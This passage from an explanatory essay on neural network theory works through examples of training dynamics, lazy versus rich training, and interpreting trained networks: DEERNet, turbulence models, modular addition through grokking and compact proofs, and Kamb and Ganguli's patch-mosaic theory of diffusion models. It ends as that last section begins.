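This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). Starting from u₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 reaches that point at about 0.75 and a mode of strength 1 at about 2.30. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached about 4% of its final value. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau between them.

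Modes are learned in order of strength because the network has two layers. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and every mode starting from zero would reach half its final value at the same time, about 0.69. With two layers, each weight's growth rate is proportional to the other weight, so a mode with small weights grows slowly at first, and a stronger mode leaves this slow phase sooner.

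The kernel equation describes the same process. For one mode, the kernel is a² + b², which equals 2u, so training the strong mode increases its kernel from 0.02 to 8. If the kernel stayed at 0.02, the mode would take about 35 units of time to reach half its final value, instead of 0.75.

Real starting weights are random and don't line up with the modes. When Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random starting weights, their formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that this match probably depends on the problem. Their training data had a branching structure like a family tree, and the networks learned broad distinctions before fine ones, as children do. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review, linear networks reproduce several other features of how children learn concepts,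 at least qualitatively.

This solution applies only to linear networks, which can compute only linear functions because W₂W₁ is equivalent to a single matrix. For example, a linear network can't model a lamp that lights when exactly one of its two switches is on. If it outputs 0 with both switches off and 1 with only one on, it must output 2 instead of 0 with both on. Extra layers change how the network learns, but not what it can represent. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on this theory to study networks that use r as their activation function.

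### Lazy and rich training

If the kernel stays fixed, the inner units respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, when their weights were random. The network learns by recombining these random responses and can't develop new features. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change substantially.

The same network can train in either way. Let a network compute abx from a single number x, and train it to output 1 when x = 1. We can start it with small weights or with one large weight:

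| Starting weights | Final weights | Kernel at start | Kernel at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | a = 1, b = 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| a = 10, b = 0 | a = 10.0005, b = 0.1 | 100 | 100.02 |

The final weights follow from Saxe and colleagues' result that a² − b² stays constant during gradient flow. Both networks reach the correct output. In the network with small initial weights, the weights grow tenfold and the kernel grows a hundredfold. In the other network, b changes by only 0.1 and the kernel by 0.02%, so a calculation that treats the kernel as constant would be almost exact.

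This network is as narrow as possible, so lazy training doesn't require great width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach proved in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that almost any differentiable model trains lazily if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. The weights then need to move very little to change the output by the required amount. Very wide networks train lazily when their outputs are divided by the square root of the width, as they usually are. Simon and colleagues explain that dividing by the width itself forces the weights to move more, so even an infinitely wide network can learn features.

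They also reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference between rich and lazy training. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, training is rich, and the weights grow and gather around the directions of the three target units. With a large multiplier, training is lazy, and the loss falls but the weights barely move. Someone who inspected the rich network's weights could discover that the target has three parts, but they would learn almost nothing about it from the lazy network's weights. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, Chizat and colleagues found that larger starting weights, which make training lazier, led to worse performance on new data.

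They then compared ordinary and lazy training on photographs from CIFAR-10. Two standard designs, VGG-11 and ResNet, classified 89.7% and 91.0% of test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 61.7% and 56.7% after lazy training. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

That conclusion is probably right, but these figures exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by not learning features. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so they hadn't finished learning what a fixed kernel can learn. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, where some eigenvalues are so small that the corresponding errors hardly shrink. They also quote results of 82.3% and 84.2% for other methods with fixed features, and 77.4% for a lazy network whose design avoids the conditioning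 problem. The advantage of ordinary training over the better fixed-feature methods is closer to 7 percentage points than to 30.

Lee and colleagues showed that some wide networks behave as the fixed-kernel theory predicts, and they suggest that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may train in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues accept that wide networks can be lazy but claim that the ones that perform well are far from it. The two groups measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher who wants to use the fixed-kernel formula on a particular network has to check whether its kernel changed during training.

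### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon, Jacot and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a physics of training, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence.

The training equations of linear networks and networks with a fixed kernel can be solved. These simple systems show researchers what to look for in complicated ones, as the pendulum and the hydrogen atom do in physics. Models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights are much harder to solve. Simon and colleagues report solutions for several special cases, but no general framework.

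Infinite width lets theorists describe a network's units as a population and ignore what each one does. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and apply it to real gases. Many theorists believe that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model divides a continuous atmosphere into cells. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that a general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained in any other way would refute it.

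The empirical laws of training include scaling laws and the edge of stability. Let c be the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, and η the step size. If the loss is a parabola in that direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. With a step size of 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum by less than the one before, and the network settles. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and the overshoots grow. When a typical network is trained on all its data at once, the curvature rises to about 2/η, here 20, and hovers there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops at that value, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

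**Hyperparameters** are the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider. Theorists have worked out how to scale the weights and step sizes with width so that the best setting stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small network and use it on a large one. The theory describes very large widths and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical ones.

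**Universal phenomena.** Networks with different designs, trained on different data, often develop similar internal representations. How similar they look depends on the measure used, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

Some laws of training are exact enough to check by hand. If a network's activation function is r, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change any output. Simon and colleagues explain that symmetries like this one lead to quantities that gradient flow conserves. For the first inner unit of the two-unit network, the conserved quantity is the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the squared outgoing weight, which is 1² + 1² − 2² = −2. After the training step of 0.01, it is −1.9989. The individual weights changed by 1.5% to 4%, while this quantity changed by about 0.05%, and with infinitely small steps it wouldn't have changed.

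Simon and colleagues want the eventual theory to have seven qualities. It should be fundamental, deriving its results from a description of training; mathematical, making unambiguous quantitative statements; and predictive, making claims that simple experiments can check. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together, though not in every detail. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

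No existing result has all seven properties. The fixed-kernel theory is fundamental, mathematical and predictive, but it isn't comprehensive, because it explains almost nothing about how internal representations develop. Scaling laws are predictive and useful, but they aren't yet fundamental, because nobody can reliably calculate from the data and the architecture how fast the loss will fall. The five lines of evidence show that many separate aspects of training follow simple equations. Simon and colleagues forecast that these will combine into one theory. They make the forecast fairly definite by listing ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade, and they answer several sceptical objections.

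The kernel equation supports their claim that the obstacle is complexity, not hidden equations. It is explicit for any network trained by gradient flow on squared error, and the only reason we can't solve it is that the kernel depends on every weight. Theorists made progress by removing that complexity, either holding the kernel constant or removing the activation functions. The process that produced the data does remain hidden, however. It doesn't affect the output we derive from a given training set, but it matters for predicting how well a network will do on data that nobody has collected yet.

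### Single outputs and averages

To explain why its network marked one scan as high-risk, a hospital needs a result about a single output. The fixed-kernel formula and Saxe and colleagues' solution, which gives a linear network's output for any input at any point in training, are both results of this kind, but they apply to networks much simpler than the hospital's. The integrated kernel equation applies to the hospital's network if someone saved the weights throughout training, but it would give a list of contributions from every training scan.

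Even the fixed-kernel formula gives a single output only if we know how the network started. In the worked example, we got 2/3 by assuming starting outputs of zero. With random starting weights, 2/3 would be the average over many networks, and individual networks would be scattered around it by an amount the theory also predicts. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts, and the mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the prediction throughout training. The hospital can therefore use the theory to predict the average and spread of outputs for a network design, but not to tell whether its own network is typical.

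Most of the other evidence for a learning mechanics concerns averages or properties of a whole network. A scaling law may correctly predict that the average loss will fall from 2.0 to 1.6 while the answers to some questions get worse. The edge of stability concerns the curvature of the whole training loss and doesn't predict any particular output. One exception is a formula that predicts individual images produced by certain diffusion models, which are networks that generate pictures from noise.

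Simon and colleagues openly prefer averages. They write that a theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless", and that statistical mechanics succeeded by giving up on individual particles. The comparison works for questions about pressure or loss, since an engineer who measures the pressure of a gas doesn't need to know what one molecule did. But a patient whose scan the network marked as high-risk wants an explanation of that one output.

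## Working out the equations a trained network has learned

Researchers can explain a single output without starting from the training. They can take the finished weights and look for a shorter formula that does the same calculation, as 2(x₁ + x₂) did for the two-unit network over part of its range. This has worked best for small networks whose tasks had a known mathematical solution, because researchers could recognise the formula when they found it.

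### Measuring distances inside a protein

To measure the distance between two points in a protein, chemists can attach a magnetic tag to each point and record how the tags affect each other. They call the technique double electron–electron resonance, or DEER. The signal oscillates at a frequency inversely proportional to the cube of the distance, so tags that are twice as far apart produce an oscillation eight times slower. A sample contains a great many molecules in slightly different shapes, and the instrument records their combined signal:

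Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr

Here γ(r, t) is the signal at time t from two tags at a distance r, and p(r) is how common each distance is. Physicists have a formula for γ, so they can easily calculate the signal from the distances. Chemists need to calculate p from Γ, which is much harder. Very different distributions of distances can produce nearly the same signal, so a little noise can make the answer very wrong. The usual remedy, called regularization, is to add a requirement, such as that p be smooth.

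In *Deep neural network processing of DEER data* (2018), Worswick, Spencer and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated signals and found them unexpectedly accurate on real ones. Amey and colleagues later tested their interpretation method on these networks, called DEERNet. They wrote that the task "was not supposed to be possible" for a plain network, yet DEERNet matched the best regularized method.

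The simplest DEERNet has two weight matrices. It takes the signal at 256 moments and returns p at 256 distances. Amey and colleagues reduced the layer between the matrices to 80 units without losing anything significant. Training took about ten minutes.

### Putting the inner units in order

DEERNet's weight matrices come out of training scrambled, so Amey and colleagues looked for a matrix P that would make the inner signals readable. Multiplying by P and then by its inverse changes nothing, so they could insert the pair without affecting any output:

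y = F₂ W₂ F₁ P⁻¹ P W₁ x

They could then study PW₁ in place of W₁. To choose P, they defined "readable" as smooth, because physical signals usually vary smoothly over time. Their measure of roughness is the sum of squared second derivatives. For a list of numbers, the second derivative is roughly the second difference. The list 1, 2, 3 has a second difference of 1 − 2·2 + 3 = 0, while 1, 3, 2 has 1 − 2·3 + 2 = −3, which adds 9 to the roughness. They used a computer to find the P that minimized the total roughness over the training set.

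With no restriction on P, the computer would fill it with zeros, which would make the signals perfectly smooth but destroy all the information. Amey and colleagues allowed only rotations, which preserve the length of every list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A rotation can still flatten any one signal, for instance by turning (3, 4) into about (3.54, 3.54), but the same rotation has to smooth the signals from every input.

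The rotated first matrix showed a regular pattern of interlocking waves. Amey and colleagues then took its Fourier transform, which rewrites signals as sums of waves and so shows which frequencies the layer takes in and which it sends out. The layer removes high frequencies, which are mostly noise, and the zero frequency, which carries a background unrelated to the oscillation. It also appears to replace each remaining frequency with roughly its cube root, which would make the relationship between frequency and distance much simpler. Tags 2 and 4 nanometres apart have frequencies in the ratio 8 to 1, and the cube roots are in the ratio 2 to 1. A preprint of the paper describes the step as a conversion "from cubic to linear".

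The second matrix turns fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances. Amey and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to split this matrix into modes. The modes' input patterns were slightly distorted sine waves, and their output patterns looked like distorted Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves that includes 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x and whose later members have more bends. The layer uses only the earlier members, so it can't produce a very jagged distribution. Amey and colleagues think this is how the network regularizes the problem, though they don't know why it uses Chebyshev polynomials in particular. They conclude that the network is "now completely interpreted".

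### A replica and a minus sign

To check their interpretation, Amey and colleagues built a replica of DEERNet from two standard filters, one for noise and one for the background, followed by a single matrix that rescales the frequencies and converts them to distances. In the example they show, the replica performs about as well as the networks. Over a large database, its filters sometimes needed adjusting, always for a physical reason.

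The replica is good evidence that filters and a linear transformation are enough for the task, but weaker evidence that DEERNet works this way, because the replica's matrix doesn't come from the network. Amey and colleagues fitted the matrix to simulated signals with known distances, so the replica would have worked just as well if they had misread W₂.

Their other check concerned a deeper DEERNet with three weight matrices. The middle matrix seemed to turn some waves upside down, for no obvious reason. Amey and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation. A transformation that preserves lengths is either a rotation or one that includes a reflection, and no gradual change can turn one kind into the other. If the solution is of one kind and the random starting weights are near the other, gradient descent can't reach the solution unless the middle layer adds a reflection. They reasoned that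 the determinant of the middle matrix, whose sign distinguishes the two kinds, should then be negative, and they found that it was.

A random matrix would pass this test half the time. The sign also depends on the arbitrary order of the units. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 1·4 − 2·3 = −2, but swapping the rows changes it to 2. Swapping two units in the layer before the middle matrix would likewise reverse the sign of its determinant while leaving the network's outputs unchanged. So we can learn almost nothing from the negative sign about how the network solves the problem.

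### Patterns that come from the method

Amey and colleagues admit that recognising the filters took an uncomfortable amount of specialist knowledge, but argue that a matrix only specialists can read is an improvement on the raw matrix, which nobody could read. Choosing the criterion for P also takes judgement. In a network that removes noise from recorded speech, they didn't expect smooth inner signals, because the input was already a list of frequencies, so they looked for a rotation that would bring the first matrix close to diagonal. By their measure, only about half of the matrix's size ended up on the main diagonal, and they left the details to specialists.

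A more serious worry is that the search for smoothness can produce some of the patterns it finds. By the algebra of the roughness measure, the best rotation always turns the strongest pattern of inner activity into a flat line, the next strongest into the slowest waves, and weaker ones into faster waves. This would happen even in a network with random weights. The sine waves at the entrance to the second layer are therefore at least partly a product of the search. The same may be true of the cube-root curve, because the search determines which inner frequency each pattern gets. Amey and colleagues reached the same interpretation for 100 separately trained networks, but this does little to remove the worry because they put all of them through the same search.

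The other findings are more secure, because rotating the inner signals can't change which input frequencies the first layer blocks or the shapes the second layer outputs. The noise filter, the background filter and the Chebyshev-like curves would therefore appear under any criterion. Running the same search on an untrained DEERNet would show how much of the rest could arise by chance.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, faced a similar danger when they studied networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, they found that the networks' internal representations of these numbers formed a helix. But this analysis is known to produce "phantom oscillations", which are wave-shaped components that can appear even when the data contain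 no waves. Kitouni and colleagues replied that the networks still made most of their predictions well when restricted to a few components, and that the pattern had details, such as a split between even and odd numbers, that phantom oscillations wouldn't explain.

They also changed the helix to see how the predictions would change. Lengthening it shifted the predicted binding energy by a constant amount, which they compare to the leading term of a standard formula in nuclear physics. Widening it sharpened the curves in the predictions, which they link to another term. These experiments are more convincing than the picture of the helix because they show that the predictions depend on the helix's shape.

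### The Fourier transform of a turbulence network

Convolutional networks slide small tables of weights, called kernels, across a grid, so their inner values keep the same spatial arrangement as the input and there is no need to search for P. *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling* (Subel, Guan and colleagues, 2023) makes use of this property. Simulating every small swirl in a turbulent fluid takes too much computation, so engineers simulate the flow on a coarse grid and add a correction for the swirls the grid misses. The paper's network predicts this correction. It has 11 layers and nearly a million weights, arranged in about 37,000 five-by-five kernels.

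Subel and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the network's own equations. Sliding a kernel across a grid multiplies each wave in the input by a fixed number, and the kernel's Fourier transform lists those numbers. In one dimension, for example, the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) leaves a constant signal unchanged and reduces the rapidly alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 to zero, so it is a low-pass filter. The kernel (−¼, ½, −¼) removes the constant signal and keeps the alternating one, so it is a high-pass filter. The activation function, however, mixes the frequencies. Subel and colleagues derived an exact formula for this mixing, but the mixing depends on where each layer's values are positive, so they worked mainly with the kernels.

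A clustering program sorted the kernels into low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters, along with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a certain width and direction. This is unsurprising, because every kernel passes some frequencies more strongly than others. It is more informative to see which filters changed when Subel and colleagues adapted the network to a different flow.

Subel and colleagues retrained parts of the network with a tenth of the original amount of data. They tried every combination of up to three hidden layers for three pairs of flows. In one pair, the new flow had a Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) 100 times higher than the old one. The best single layer to retrain was always the second, close to the input. The usual advice, mostly from work on image classification, is to retrain the layers nearest the output.

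The kernels may explain why retraining the second layer works best. In all three cases, the large-scale part of the correction differed in the new flow. Retraining the second layer turned a few nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters, which act on large-scale patterns. Retraining the tenth layer produced other filters and hardly changed the large-scale part of the last hidden layer's activity.

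This explanation is more useful than a list of filters because it connects the weights to a decision an engineer has to make. But Subel and colleagues found the best layer by trial and explained it afterwards, so the explanation's value for new flows still needs testing. They propose choosing the layer in advance by examining how the loss responds to small changes in each layer, and accept that their findings may be specific to these flows and this design. They also say it is still difficult to understand what the whole network has learned.

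Pedram Hassanzadeh, who led the research, calls the work "the first rigorous framework" for using deep networks on complex systems such as the climate, in a press release reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Scientific AI's Black Box Is No Match for 200-Year-Old Method*. The Fourier transform of the equations is rigorous in the sense used here, but the explanation of why the second layer works best depends on experiments. A later study of ocean turbulence, *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025), also found low-pass, high-pass and Gabor filters. It adds that naming the filters doesn't fully explain how the kernels process information at different scales.

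### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known formula recovered from a trained network is for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers go from 0 to 4 and then start again, so 3 + 4 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

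Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. With a modulus of P, the number a gets the angle A = 2πka/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents each input by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

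It then scores each candidate answer c, with angle C, as cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches A + B.

We can work through 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1. The angles are 216° and 288°, with cosines −0.809 and 0.309 and sines −0.588 and −0.951. The identities give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588, which belong to the angle 144°, the position of the number 2. The scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
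|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Modulo 113, one frequency isn't enough to clearly separate the right answer from the others. At frequency 14, a candidate that is 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, the candidate 8 away would score 1.40, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 away, would score 2.59.

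The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When they removed the five key frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance, but removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. The formula is much shorter than the network, holds for pairs the network never saw in training, and predicts the effects of interventions that could have contradicted it.

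It also helps to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the key frequencies separately from the rest during training and saw the trigonometric mechanism develop steadily while the network was still failing on new pairs. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) removed the memorised answers.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add on a circle in a different way. Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "clock" and this one the "pizza" in 2023, according to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). A pizza network adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of adding their angles, so this step needs no multiplication. Kitouni and colleagues describe a version that people could use themselves, by finding the midpoint between the two numbers and reading the answer from the label on the slice where it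 falls.

Modulo 5, 3 and 4 add up to 2, as do 1 and 1, but the midpoints of these pairs lie in opposite directions, at 252° and 72°. The pizza therefore has ten slices, two for each answer. The midpoint of 3 and 4 is 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge, but that of 0 and 2 is only 0.31 of the way because those numbers are farther apart. A pizza network's score for the right answer therefore depends on the distance between the inputs, whereas the clock formula always gives the right answer the same score.

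A good fit doesn't always reveal which method a network uses. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock and pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated by the other method. Nanda and colleagues had a better fit, 95%, and had also found the products of sines and cosines inside the network. But a researcher who tried only one formula and stopped at 80% could easily have described the wrong mechanism. Measuring how much the score depends on distance separates the two methods much better. On a scale where higher values mean less dependence, Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network.

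Trained networks use both methods, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changing the training settings could produce either one. So even when the mathematics is this simple, we can't identify the mechanism from the task and the correct answers alone.

The choice of mathematical tool can also make a mechanism look more complicated than it is. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had used the wrong kind of Fourier transform. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5. Since 2⁴ = 1, the exponents start again after 3, so 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2.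 A transform based on these exponents needs only a few frequencies, and shows that the network turns multiplication into addition on a circle. As with the choice of P for DEERNet, whether the weights looked readable depended on the researchers' assumptions. But the choice of transform here rests on a fact about multiplication that anyone can check, rather than a preference for smooth signals.

### Why training produces waves

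The trigonometric formula describes the trained network but doesn't explain why training produces it. Part of the answer concerns the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and its closest rival for weights of a given overall size. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports a proof that the solution with waves maximizes this margin. Weight decay favours small weights, so it tends to favour a solution that gets a large gap from them. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that grokking doesn't occur without regularization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) takes a related approach and hypothesizes that only two families of circuits, those that generalize and those that memorize, matter for the loss in this task.

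A proof about the margin shows which solution is best, but not that gradient descent will reach it from random starting weights. It also doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequency 14. If we double every number modulo 113, correct sums remain correct, but a wave of frequency 14 in the new numbers has a frequency of 28 in the old ones. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer one frequency over the other, so the choice must depend on the starting weights and the pairs used in training.

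*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theory to sums of more than two numbers, starting from a simplified network. Its experiments with transformers also found waves, and showed that grokking becomes weaker as the number of inputs rises from two to five. But according to the paper, it is still difficult to explain fully in theory how transformers do modular addition. Researchers therefore have a good formula for the network trained on this task, but have only partly derived that formula from training.

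### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

A fit of 95% doesn't show whether the missing 5% ever leads to a wrong answer. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They judge an explanation by whether it allows a short proof that the network is accurate. Gross describes the approach in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*.

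Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is without understanding it, by running it on every possible input. Checking no inputs proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, and if the network is always right, checking half of them proves that it is at least 50%. An explanation has value by this standard if it gives a better guarantee for the same amount of checking. Gross therefore measures the length of the proof (or the time needed to check it) and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. He doesn't count the time researchers spend finding the proof.

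Gross and colleagues tried this on very small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. Running one on every possible set of four numbers takes about a minute. For sets of 20, Gross estimates that it would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4. If there are 64 possible numbers, four inputs give about 16.8 million combinations, and each further input multiplies the total by 64.

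A shorter proof groups the inputs. One of Gross's groupings uses the largest number, the next largest, and the number at the position where the network outputs its answer. That gives at most 64³ cases, or about 262,000, however many inputs there are. For each case, a program uses the weights to calculate the worst result any input in the group could produce. A separate mathematical argument shows that the program's guarantee holds for any weights.

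Gross reports that understanding the network made it possible to do better than running it on every input. He also says that proofs of a reasonable length require such understanding. This is plausible, because a proof has to leave out most of the calculation, and someone has to know what is safe to omit. But a few tiny networks aren't enough to establish this for networks in general.

Researchers have since applied the approach to modular addition, and Nanda and colleagues' formula shows what a short proof might look like. The formula's score depends only on how far a candidate answer is from the right one, so we can check 112 differences instead of 12,769 sums. When the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59. If all the network's scores are within 1.2 of the formula's, the network must therefore be right on every sum.

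Proving that last condition is the hard part. The 95% fit is an average, so it allows a few large errors. Small errors can be a problem too. Suppose each of the 512 hidden units in the network's middle layer adds an error of 0.01 to a score, either positive or negative. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.23, which is harmless. But a proof has to cover the worst case unless it can rule that case out, and in the worst case all the errors have the same sign and add up to 5.12. This proof would then guarantee nothing, even if the formula describes the network very well and the network never makes a mistake.

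A false explanation usually leads to a poor guarantee, because the network's scores are far from the ones the explanation predicts. Compact proofs therefore offer some protection against mistaking the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm. But a correct explanation can also lead to a poor guarantee if it leaves many small residuals unexplained, and we can't tell from the guarantee alone which is the case.

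Gross regards this randomness as the biggest obstacle to larger proofs. Researchers he advises are trying to retrain networks so that the useless small terms disappear. That won't remove interference from parts of a network that are useful elsewhere. For example, two random lists of many numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they interfere very little, but confirming this for 10,000 lists means comparing about 50 million pairs. Gross suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones that are easier to check, and says he hasn't yet met a fundamental barrier.

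The other option is to accept less than a proof. With the kind of heuristic argument that ARC studies, we could presume that the 512 errors are independent unless we find a reason to think otherwise. We could then use the estimate of 0.23 and conclude that the network is almost certainly right, but we would lose the guarantee against a rare input on which the errors reinforce each other.

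## Predicting the images of a diffusion model from a formula

The formulas for DEERNet and modular addition came from the weights of trained networks. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) derive a formula that doesn't contain the network's weights. They start from the training images and two assumptions about the network, and use the formula to predict the individual images that small diffusion models produce.

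### Turning noise into a picture

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. During training, a computer takes a clean image X, adds random noise to every pixel, and feeds the result to the network:

x = X + s · (random noise)

Here s is the noise level. The network outputs a guess at the clean image, and the loss is the squared error of that guess. (Working models also shrink the image as the noise grows, but this only amounts to a change of units.)

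To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. At each step the network estimates the clean image, and the program moves every pixel part of the way towards that estimate. If a step cuts the noise level by 10%, each pixel moves 10% of the way. Kamb and Ganguli mostly use a version that adds no fresh randomness, so each starting noise always gives the same picture, and the formula has a single correct result to predict.

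### A perfect denoiser copies its training images

Suppose a network did its training task perfectly. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all the training images X₁, X₂ and so on, each weighted by the probability that it is the one underneath the noise:

guess(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Xᵢ
wᵢ = exp(−‖x − Xᵢ‖²/2s²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − Xⱼ‖²/2s²)

The expression ‖x − Xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the two images, so training images that resemble the noisy image get more weight.

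In a small example, the training set has two images with two pixels each, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The noise level is 1 and the noisy image is (0.9, −0.5). Its squared distances from the two training images are 2.26 and 3.86, which give weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The guess for each pixel is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The program moves the noisy image towards (0.38, 0.38), which brings it closer to (+1, +1) and increases the weight of that training image at the next step. When the noise is gone, the image is exactly (+1, +1). Any other starting noise also leads to one of the two training images, unless it is equally far from both.

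The same feedback occurs with 50,000 photographs, so a perfect denoiser can only reproduce its training set, as several researchers had shown before Kamb and Ganguli. Diffusion models that produce new pictures must therefore be solving their training task imperfectly, and the formula is meant to describe how their solutions differ from the perfect one.

### One patch at a time

Kamb and Ganguli's first assumption is locality: the guess for a pixel depends only on a small patch of the noisy image around it. In the two-pixel example, the smallest patch is the pixel itself. The first pixel, 0.9, is much closer to +1 than to −1, so the weights are 0.86 for +1 and 0.14 for −1, and the guess is 0.72. For the second pixel, −0.5, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the guess is −0.46. The two pixels now move in opposite directions, and the final picture is (+1, −1), which isn't in the training set.

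When each pixel is denoised alone, all four combinations of +1 and −1 can appear. For n pixels there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰⁸ for a 32 by 32 image, although the training set still contains only two images.

Nearly all of those would look like static, but larger patches impose some order. Kamb and Ganguli consider a training set with one black image and one white one, using patches of three by three pixels. Every pixel in a finished picture must then have the same colour as the majority of its patch. A white stripe two pixels wide can survive on a black background, but a stripe one pixel wide can't, because each of its pixels has three white pixels in its patch and six black ones.

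The second assumption is equivariance, meaning the network processes every position in the image the same way. A patch of the noisy image can then match training patches from any position. Suppose the training set is the single image (+1, −1). If each pixel is compared only with training pixels in the same position, the result is always (+1, −1). With equivariance, each pixel can become +1 or −1, so one training image can produce four images. Without locality, equivariance only adds shifted copies of whole training images to the possible outputs.

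Both assumptions suit convolutional networks, whose small tables of weights are the same at every position. Let xₚ be the patch of the noisy image around pixel p, let Q stand for each patch of the same size in the training images, and let Q₀ be the central pixel of Q. The formula is

guess for pixel p = Σ_Q w_Q Q₀
w_Q = exp(−‖xₚ − Q‖²/2s²) / Σ_R exp(−‖xₚ − R‖²/2s²)

where R runs over the same patches as Q. It is the earlier formula with patches in place of whole images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that no other denoiser subject to the two assumptions has a smaller expected squared error. They also prove that if the process settles down, each pixel of the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch most similar to its surroundings. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

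One correction to the formula accounts for the edges of the image. Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which indicate how close a patch is to the border. The formula therefore compares a patch that overlaps the border only with training patches that overlap it in the same way.

These proofs are rigorous, but they only describe the best denoiser that satisfies the assumptions. Experiments are needed to test whether training produces a network like that.

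### The formula against trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network. One was an eight-layer ResNet, in which each output pixel can depend on at most a 17-by-17 patch. The other was a U-Net, which processes the image at three scales and can use all of it. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and faces (CelebA). They then gave the formula and each network the same 100 samples of starting noise.

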